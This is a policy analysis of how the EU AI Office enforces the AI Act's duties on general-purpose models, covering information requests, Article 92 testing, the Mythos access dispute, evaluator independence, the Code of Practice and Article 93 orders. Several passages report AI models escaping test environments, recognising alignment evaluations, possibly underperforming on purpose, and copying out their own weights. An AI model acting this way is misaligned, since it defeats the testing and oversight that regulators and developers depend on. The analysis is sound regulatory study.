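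Some companies did not answer the AI Office's informal questions about copyright, and the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered did not satisfy the Office. Informal talks have no binding deadline, and outsiders cannot see whether they are achieving anything. They also favour companies that are good at talking to regulators. In August the AI Office wrote mainly to companies it had less contact with, which made sense for missing copyright summaries. This approach was riskier for safety, because the developers in closest contact with the Office may also have the most capable models, and informal answers expose them to less legal risk.

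Formal requests also have drawbacks, because lawyers tend to take over the correspondence and answer only the exact question asked. A regulator that does not yet understand a company's systems may ask the wrong question.

The AI Office could use dialogue to find out how a company works and which records it keeps, then send a short formal request for the most important facts, such as when staff first noticed an incident. After an incident, it should send that request within days, even if the company is cooperating, because memories fade, companies delete logs, and the AI Office cannot enter their premises to look for records.

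## Testing a model, and the staff to do it

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office test a model to check what its developer has said about it in documents and written answers. As of early December 2026, the Office does not appear to have used this power. Stanciuc reported that the Commission had sent only requests for information in its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic.

### When the AI Office may test a model

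The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for evaluating a model. The AI Office may test any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the Office's formal requests have not produced enough information. It may also test a model in the systemic-risk tier to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.

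If the Office evaluates a model on the compliance ground, the developer could object that its written answers were sufficient. The systemic-risk ground will usually be easier to use for the most advanced models, because it requires no earlier request or suspected breach, and the words "in particular" mean that the Office need not wait for an alert. The article does not stop the Commission from later using the results as evidence of a breach.

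In either case, the Office must first consult the European AI Board, made up of member state representatives, but it does not need the Board's consent. Before asking for access, the Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's internal testing and safeguards.

Testing before release is harder to compel. Virkkunen called it "key to reducing risk" in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, but the Act makes the provider responsible for it. A developer could refuse access to an unreleased model by citing the Act's exclusion for research models, which would reopen the dispute about the summer's incidents. Compulsory tests will probably begin only after customers have the model.

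### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lists the options in more detail. The right-hand column of this table gives typical uses for each.

| Access | What evaluators could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send the model large numbers of test questions, as a business customer would |
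| Internal access | Test versions that customers cannot use, such as one without safety filters |
| Source code | Check how the filters and monitoring around the model work |
| Model weights | Fine-tune the model to see whether its safeguards come off, or study its internal workings |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examine the security and isolation of the machines that run the model |
| System state during an interaction | Pause an agent partway through a task, change what it has in front of it, and let it continue |

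The Commission can demand any level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the regulation does not cap access there. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights to check whether a chatbot answers a list of questions safely.

The Commission demands access in a decision that specifies the type of access and the deadline. The decision can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. A thorough test of an agent may take thousands of long runs, and without that minimum a provider could offer a connection too slow to complete them.

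The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions could train its next model on them, or prepare its defence before the Commission had finished. But logs help developers notice when a model has escaped, as they did at Anthropic. If the Commission tests a model's hacking abilities with the developer's logs switched off, it will need to keep its own records and make sure the model cannot escape.

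A developer might challenge a demand for its weights in court. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of the Act but cannot extend it, and Article 92 does not mention weights. Weights fit fairly well under "further appropriate technical means", but they are a developer's most valuable secret, and a copy in Brussels would be a target for theft. The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by working with the weights on the developer's own machines.

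If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to the same maximum as for other breaches, but cannot enter the company's premises and connect to the model itself.

### The dispute over Mythos

Before August 2026, the EU depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, saying that it could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities. It offered a preview only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. According to The Next Web, these were about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies at the start of June, and some British financial institutions had recently gained access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was one of the first organisations outside the United States to test Mythos, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity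 agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

The Commission met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to its Mythos model. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask in person. That month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to Mythos.

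Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would use Mythos securely, according to Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

While they were negotiating, the US export controls of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5, so Anthropic disabled both models. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order shut out ENISA, but that some early users, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but at first only approved American organisations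 could use Mythos 5.

On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Techzine reported that the agency may use the model only for defensive purposes and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which safeguards were active in ENISA's version, though these could affect the test results. OpenAI had been much quicker. It had already provided GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release on 3 September, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

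Compulsory access could have shortened the negotiations over terms, which lasted about three months. In May, a spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission could then have set a deadline and threatened a fine. Anthropic reached an agreement within six weeks of the powers taking effect, but the Commission has not said whether the prospect of compulsion influenced the company.

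Even with this power, the other obstacles would have remained. Article 92 gives access to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so ENISA would have needed a formal role in the evaluation. The article covers only testing, but Virkkunen wanted Europeans to be able to use such models to defend themselves. Anthropic might also have argued that a preview offered mainly to American organisations was not on the EU market.

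The American order would have been the hardest obstacle. The Commission's staff have to be EU citizens, so a ban on access by foreign nationals would have covered nearly all of them. Anthropic would have had to disobey either the US government or the Commission, and as an American company it would almost certainly have obeyed the US government. The conflict did not arise because the order ended a month before the Commission's powers began, but another order could create it at any time.

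The Commission is working with ENISA on a blueprint to help developers decide who gets access to advanced models and on what terms. It also plans to have a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026.

### Finding independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It can choose them through an open call, draw up a standing list, hire them through public procurement, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and have adequate security.

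The experts must also be independent of AI developers. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months.

Many of the best-qualified organisations have contracts with AI developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. If the Commission wanted METR to test an OpenAI model in early 2027, it would have to consider METR's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI could also object to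 an evaluator that worked only with Anthropic, because the evaluator would have a contract with OpenAI's main rival.

Evaluators have proposed a looser standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern. The evaluators should also have no other significant business with these companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still have an agreement that counts against it under the EU's test, which treats paid consulting and permission to study a model the same way.

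The terms of such agreements could also matter, because an assessor bound by confidentiality might already know about a flaw but be unable to tell the AI Office freely. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

The regulation requires the Commission to take an expert's contracts into account, but a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The developer can object to an appointment, but its objection is a ground for ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. The Commission could reasonably accept an evaluator whose only tie to a developer is a research agreement, as long as it explains why. Rejecting all such evaluators would exclude many of the people who have worked most closely with the latest models.

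The AI Office's other work could make this shortage worse. The Office wants developers to use qualified external evaluators under Article 55, and it is designing a system to score those evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office discussed the proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July. The Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside companies for long periods, including whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. The Commission may want to appoint the same people who evaluate models for developers to run its own tests, and each new agreement they make with a developer makes such an appointment easier to challenge.

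Public funding could support evaluators that do not work for developers. Without steady government funding, few organisations could afford to give up developer contracts for a year just to become easier to appoint.

### How many people the AI Office has

At the end of July 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. These are the most detailed staff figures, and they come from a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

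Other counts differ slightly. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told an MEP in June that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. Most of them had technical backgrounds. In late July, The Next Web reported that the unit evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. All three figures are probably for the same unit, and staff turnover or different ways of counting temporary staff could explain the gap. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said about 35 people worked on enforcement, which could refer to either the safety team or the compliance team.

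The two teams have 72 people in total, about half of the Office's staff. They also have to read developers' safety reports, answer companies' questions and prepare legal cases, which leaves far fewer than 72 to test models at any one time.

The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts for the Office's new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Some of the new staff will probably also work on the AI systems that the Digital Omnibus placed under the Office's supervision.

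In May 2026, German MEP Axel Voss and four MEPs from other political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". Voss had earlier called for at least 200 staff in the two teams alone.

### Pay, hiring and the British comparison

The Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160, but in July 2026 it still had only 145.

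Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with little tax. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The citizenship rule excludes American and British specialists, and political pressure to balance nationalities narrows the choice further. When Transformer published its article, the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December.

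The UK's AI Security Institute has found it easier to recruit than the AI Office has. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and it has been able to pay more than the usual civil service rates. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. At least two people left the AI Office for the Institute in 2025.

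The comparison is not quite fair, because the Institute does not enforce a law and can concentrate on research and testing. Still, it tested Mythos months before ENISA did, without any power to demand access. Developers have reason to cooperate with skilled testers who can find problems their own staff missed. But voluntary access can end with the next version of a model. A source told Techzine that the Institute, like ENISA, had not received Mythos 5.1.

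### Buying expertise

The AI Office also pays contractors to help it assess models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million, divided into six contracts. Five of them cover specific risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- "sociotechnical" risks.

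The cyber contract was worth up to €2 million, and the CBRN and loss-of-control contracts up to €1.8 million each, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*.

A group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, won the CBRN contract. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI said the group would spend three years modelling how AI could help someone cause harm, developing tests and red-teaming models. The group will also propose risk thresholds, which could help the Office decide what a test result means. FAR.AI's partners are SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, with three subcontractors. SecureBio also develops such tests for the US government (SecureBio, 2026). In *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (February 2026), the consultancy Technopolis Group announced that it would work on sociotechnical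 risks.

These are small budgets for the work involved. If FAR.AI's group receives the full €1.8 million, it will have €600,000 a year to share among six organisations, less than some AI companies pay a single researcher.

The tender was meant to support evaluations under Article 92, among other tasks, and the implementing regulation allows the Commission to appoint experts through procurement. The Commission would still have to check the contractors' independence before using them in a case. The independence test covers ties to developers and does not mention campaigning, but a developer could argue in court that SaferAI was biased because it helped organise a public letter in July urging the Commission to use its new powers.

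### What tests cannot settle

Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but rarely that it lacks one. A model may fail a hacking task because the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time, and somebody else may later get it to succeed. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full abilities *elicitation*, and a developer and a regulator can disagree in good faith about how much is enough. Evaluators also have to test for the gravest risks indirectly. For example, they cannot let a model help someone build a biological weapon, so they test it on parts of the process and ask experts how much its answers would help.

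Evaluation methods are also fairly new. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that no standards existed for evaluations of general-purpose models, even though the Act required them. They wanted evaluations to produce results that are sound within the test itself (internal validity), that hold outside it (external validity), and that other evaluators can reproduce.

An international network of government institutes, which includes the EU, completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluating AI in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under the guidance, evaluators should report how they elicited a model's abilities and how uncertain their results are. But the network's members were still discussing how to test agents, the kind of AI involved in the summer's break-ins. A developer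 facing a fine could therefore challenge the Commission's testing method as well as its results.

External validity is especially hard to achieve when a model can recognise a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. Such a model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's incidents in the summer, by contrast, involved mistaking a real target for a simulated one.

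The deeper forms of access in the implementing regulation could help here. With a model's weights, evaluators can look for internal signs that it has identified a task as a possible test, and try to suppress them. If they can change the system's state, they can place the model in the middle of a realistic task. An ordinary API allows much less of this, so the Commission has a good reason to ask for deeper access. Even then, evaluators could not be certain that the model had stopped treating the task as a possible test.

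Test results also go out of date quickly. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 when Anthropic already had Mythos 5.1, and the British results from December are for Mythos 5.2. The Commission would have to show that its findings about one version still applied to the next, or test again.

A test also cannot establish what a company knew or did in the past. A new test of GPT-5.6 Sol might show whether the model still tries to break out of a weak test environment, but the Commission would need messages and records to establish whether OpenAI's staff noticed a warning in May and ignored it. Records of ordinary use can also show how a model behaves outside tests, so the AI Office should request them alongside any evaluation.

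## Proving that a developer has broken its duties

A test result or an internal message proves a breach only if the law specifies what the developer should have done. The Act specifies very little of this for the most advanced models. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but doesn't define how much risk is too much. Suppose a model can find security holes better than most human experts, and its developer adds filters that block nine in ten attempts to misuse it. Neither the developer nor the Commission can tell from the Act whether that is enough.

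Technical standards would normally settle such questions. Under EU product law, European standards bodies turn general duties into detailed requirements, and the law presumes that a company complies if it follows one of these *harmonised standards*. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no harmonised standard for the duties on general-purpose models. If the European Commission requests one and the standards bodies deliver it late or do poor work, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. Until a standard or common specifications exist, the Code of Practice serves as a substitute, which the Commission describes as temporary.

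### What the Code asks of developers

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover the duties in Article 53. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models in the systemic-risk tier. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces that chapter's ten commitments.

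A company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability and describes the safeguards the company would need at each one. The Framework also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. At least once a year, the company must check whether the Framework still suits its models and record every time it failed to follow the Framework, and why. An investigator would want to see that record early.

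The company then identifies each model's risks. It must always consider loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It also looks for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights or public health, and writes scenarios of how each might come about.

The analysis combines tests of the model with other information, such as incident databases and interviews with experts. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it would. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, which it can express as a number or in a word such as "moderate".

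Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it sets itself. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or people get around its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go on developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. The Code sets no maximum probability or severity of harm, so the point at which a company must stop depends on its own criteria.

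Safeguards must withstand people who try to trick the model or retrain it to remove them. The security rules are more concrete. A company must protect an unreleased model against outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It must also guard against insiders, which under the Code include AI models. The listed protections include running models in isolated environments so that they cannot copy their own weights out. These rules do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, so the exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve.

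Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Independent evaluators are scarce, so a company's claim that it could not find one is easy to believe. The European Commission has also said it will take the immaturity of the field into account when it enforces the Act.

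The company explains its reasoning in the Model Report, including the conditions under which it would no longer consider the risks acceptable. The report also contains all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so the AI Office can examine what the model did as well as its scores. After release, the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents by the Code's deadlines.

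The remaining commitments deal with organisation and record-keeping. One way to satisfy the Code's rule on responsibilities is to have a senior executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) provides a detailed checklist for this part of the Code. A regulator could check some of the items on such a list against an organisation chart, so they are much easier to enforce than a duty to keep risk acceptable.

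### The Code's legal status

According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission could therefore accept that a company had followed every step and still find that its safeguards were too weak.

Breaking the Code does not automatically breach the Act either. If a signatory gives its evaluators 10 business days instead of the 20 the Code suggests, its assessment may still satisfy Article 55. The Code also allows alternatives that achieve equal or better safety. But signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, so a company that relies on a gap in the wording will find its conduct harder to defend.

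The Code has more influence in practice than its legal status suggests. The European Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and will trust them more. It may also count following the Code in a company's favour when it sets a fine. It suggests that developers that have not signed compare their own measures with those in the Code, which is called a *gap analysis*. These developers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

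A company that refuses to sign the Code will therefore still be compared with it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from an AI governance research centre, notes that the Commission draws on the Code when it assesses other approaches. Mätzler concludes from the first formal requests for information that the AI Office expected providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way.

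### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, and many smaller companies that probably have no model in the systemic-risk tier. The list contains no Chinese model developer.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. It objected in particular to the copyright rules. xAI must show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties, and it doesn't get the benefits of signing for those duties. In a case about dangerous capabilities, it is in the same position as a full signatory.

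Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Soares reported a year later that Meta still had not signed, and the company was not on the Commission's list of signatories in September. Christoph argued in May 2026 that the AI Office could give companies like Meta a reason to sign by visibly asking more of those that had not. The Office has not published enough about its requests to show whether it asks more of them.

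Besides signing the Code, OpenAI explained in late July how its work on safety, security and transparency matches it, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. This public statement could later help the Commission, which can compare it with the company's records.

Signatories also meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and is supposed to make companies apply the Code consistently. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about models' use and behaviour could supplement tests before release. The meeting also covered web crawling and copyright opt-outs, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

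The Taskforce could usefully discuss forecasts of when models will reach the next level of capability, because the Code lets companies base their estimates on forecasts they make together. If the leading developers agreed in January that their models would probably reach a dangerous level of hacking ability by the summer, none of them could easily claim in August to have been surprised.

### A model close to its own threshold

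Suppose a signatory's Framework says that a model reaches the highest cyber level once it can carry out half of a set of realistic attacks without help. At that level, the company must allow only vetted customers to use the model. Shortly before release, a new model succeeds in 9 of 20 attacks, or 45 per cent. The company concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it to everyone.

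The AI Office would start with the safety margin. If the 20 attacks are a fair sample, 9 successes are consistent with a true success rate between about 26 and 66 per cent. Even 90 successes in 200 attacks would give a range of about 38 to 52 per cent, which still includes the threshold. The company would need another reason to think the model was safely below the threshold, such as evidence that the test attacks were easier than real ones. If the company treats 45 per cent as a pass in its Model Report and does not discuss uncertainty, it has not followed the Code.

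The company's forecast matters too, because the Code requires it to act when a risk will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. If the company had predicted that its models would reach the highest level within two months, it should have prepared the stricter safeguards before release. The AI Office would also check whether the company had recently moved the threshold. The company might have a good scientific reason for raising it from 40 to 50 per cent a week before release, but it must describe how and why it changed the Framework.

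None of this proves a breach of Article 55. Even if the model had reached the higher level, the company could show that the risk was acceptable because its filters blocked nearly all attempts to use the model for attacks. The Commission would have a much stronger case if outside testers had got past the filters with a well-known technique, and a stronger one still if they had told the company before the release.

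### What the Commission would have to prove

Breaches of Article 55 fall roughly into two groups. A *procedural* breach means that the company failed to do something, such as assess a risk or report an incident on time. A *substantive* breach means that it took the required steps but did not do enough to reduce the risk. For a signatory, the cases would look like this:

| Alleged breach | What the Commission would have to show | Likely evidence |
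|---|---|---|
| Missing assessment | The company released the model without assessing a systemic risk it should have identified | A gap in the Model Report; test logs dated after the release |
| Late incident report | The event was a serious incident, and the company delayed unduly after learning that its model was involved | Internal alerts and messages; the date of the first report |
| Inadequate mitigation | The safeguards left too much risk at EU level, and the company could have done more | The company's own Framework; external evaluations; the Commission's tests; other developers' safeguards |

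Procedural cases depend mostly on dates and documents, so a small team of lawyers and engineers could handle them. A company accused of missing an assessment might reply that the Code required less of it because the model was about as safe as an earlier one. To use that exception, the company must have compared the two models on suitable benchmarks and found no material increase in risk, and the AI Office can ask for the scores.

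A late Model Report is weaker evidence of a breach of the Act than a late incident report, because the Act requires incidents to be reported "without undue delay" but does not mention Model Reports. A company that finished a sound assessment before release and sent its Model Report three weeks late broke the Code but perhaps not Article 55. A signatory that misses the Code's five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks would have to explain why its delay was not undue.

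The parties may first dispute whether the developer had to report the event. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, but the European Commission interprets the reporting duty to include serious breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks. This interpretation is not binding, and it still leaves some doubt about whether the duty covers an attack by a model on another company, rather than an attack on the model's developer.

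Inadequate mitigation is the hardest breach to prove, because the Commission has to say how much mitigation would have been adequate. It can show that the company broke its own rules, for example by releasing a model without the safeguards its Framework required. It can also argue that the rules were too lenient, but it would then have to persuade a court that the company accepted too much risk. The Commission would probably prefer the first approach, since the company wrote the standard and would struggle to call it unreasonable.

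### Cases against companies that have not signed

Without the Code, the Commission would have to prove the same breaches of the Act with fewer documents.

- **Missing assessment.** The company has no Model Report to examine, so the Commission would request its technical documentation and look for missing risks. It would have to show that the duty to assess covered a given risk without being able to say that the company had promised to assess it.
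- **Late incident report.** No fixed deadline applies, so the Commission would have to show that the delay was undue in the circumstances. It could point out that signatories have agreed to report within two to 15 days. The evidence of when staff knew would be the same kind of messages and alerts.
- **Inadequate mitigation.** The Commission would need to rely more on its own tests and on what other developers do. Any safety policy that the company has published voluntarily would also help, and Meta published one in February 2025.

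Article 55 gives the Commission one advantage by requiring a provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. If the provider sends the AI Office nothing, the Commission can argue that the provider has broken this duty, and need not first prove that its model is dangerous. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page gives these companies a secure channel for reporting how they intend to comply, so they could hardly claim not to know where to send the information.

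A gap analysis, which compares a company's measures with the Code's, could make a case against a non-signatory almost as easy as one against a signatory. If it shows that the company has no equivalent of the Code's external evaluations, the company has to explain what it does instead. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already committed to. An updated comparison would help the Commission show that a safeguard the company lacked was normal practice in the industry.

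### Intent or negligence

To fine a provider under Article 101, the Commission must also show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can order changes to a model without proving either. A provider acts intentionally if, for example, its managers read a test result above their own threshold and release the model without the required safeguards. It acts negligently if it should have known better, perhaps because it skipped a test that every comparable developer runs.

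The EU's Court of Justice has not yet interpreted this part of the AI Act, but it has interpreted similar rules in other laws. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, it held that an authority can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking. The company's management did not have to know about the conduct. If the same approach applies to the AI Act, a warning that reached only a team of engineers could still count against the developer. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court held that a company cannot escape a fine by showing that its lawyers wrongly told it that its conduct was legal.

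A developer's best defence would be that nobody could have known what Article 55 required. No harmonised standard exists, experts disagree about how to test models, and the Commission has acknowledged that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent. This defence could work well if the Commission argues that the developer's criteria were too lenient. It would hardly help a developer that ignored its own criteria or knew about an incident for weeks without reporting it.

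Signing the Code can make negligence easier to prove, because a signatory has to record its thresholds, its main decisions and the occasions when it did not follow its Framework, and the AI Office can request these records. A company might respond by not signing, or by signing and writing a vague Framework. Not signing gives only limited protection, because the Code is public and a non-signatory's lawyers will have read it.

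### Companies that set their own standard

The main criticism of this arrangement is that developers set the standards they must meet. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that safety depends on choices such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that companies do not have to account for these choices or disclose them as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them.

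The Code requires signatories to explain their main decisions on risk, though mostly only to the AI Office. GovAI found that even the AI Office would have trouble comparing developers' evaluations of biological risk, because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also found that the evaluations covered trusted access programmes, which give selected users access to a model, less consistently than ordinary public release.

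Letting developers set their own standards also rewards vague promises. A developer that promises to restrict access at a low level of capability can easily break that promise, while one that promises only to "strengthen safeguards as appropriate" almost never will. GovAI recommends that companies link each capability threshold to a specific response, which would make it much clearer when a company had broken its commitment.

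Defenders of the Code can answer that a written commitment, even a lenient one, is much easier to check than a general duty to mitigate risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Without it, the Commission would have to define adequate testing from scratch in its first case, against a company with better engineers. This argument is convincing for procedural breaches, where the Code provides dates and lists of documents, but less convincing for mitigation, where the AI Office can end up carefully checking compliance with a standard that is too low.

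Nobody appears to have published a study in 2026 that scores how well companies follow the Code. The nearest is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The study measures how good the companies' promises are, but it does not test whether the companies keep them, which outsiders could hardly do from published summaries. The AI Office, which receives the full Frameworks and Model Reports, could publish an anonymised comparison that shows each company where its thresholds are unusually lenient.

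## Ordering changes, restrictions or withdrawal

Once the Commission has evidence against a developer, Article 93 lets it order the developer to change its model or take it off the EU market. It can do this without imposing a fine. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power.

### What the Commission can order

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure, which the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

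- **Point (a):** steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the training summary and the authorised representative.
- **Point (b):** measures to mitigate risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level.
- **Point (c):** restricting the supply of the model on the EU market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

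The word "request" is misleading because the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure, up to the same maximum as for breaking the Act itself (European Commission, *Article 101*).

Providers should have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, the general law on checking products, according to *Recital 164* (Future of Life Institute). Under the regulation's text (EUR-Lex, 2024), an authority must state its exact grounds and give the company at least ten working days to respond before it issues an order. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. An ordinary order against a model therefore takes at least two weeks, while an urgent one could take effect the same day.

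### Whether the article leaves out the systemic-risk duties

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for the most advanced models. Suppose an employee tells the AI Office that a developer keeps the weights of such a model on badly protected servers. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity, but the Commission cannot use point (a) to make the developer fix the servers, and it cannot use point (b) until it has carried out an evaluation. Point (c) does not require an evaluation first, so the Commission could more easily order the developer to withdraw the model than to fix the servers.

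There appears to be no published legal commentary on this omission, so any answer must rest on the Act's wording. Christoph summarises the article as letting the AI Office require providers to comply with their obligations, without distinguishing between Articles 53 and 55.

The Commission could sometimes avoid this problem by evaluating the model. This could work for the badly protected servers, since the Commission can demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. It would not work for a developer that failed to report an incident, because testing a model does not show whether its developer sent a report on time.

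The Commission could also use point (c) to impose a limited, conditional restriction, such as forbidding the developer to take on new European customers until it secures its servers. The developer would probably object that EU law requires the least restrictive measure that will work, and that an order to secure the servers would be less restrictive. The Commission could reply that the Act gives it no power to issue such an order, and that the developer can end the restriction at any time by securing the servers.

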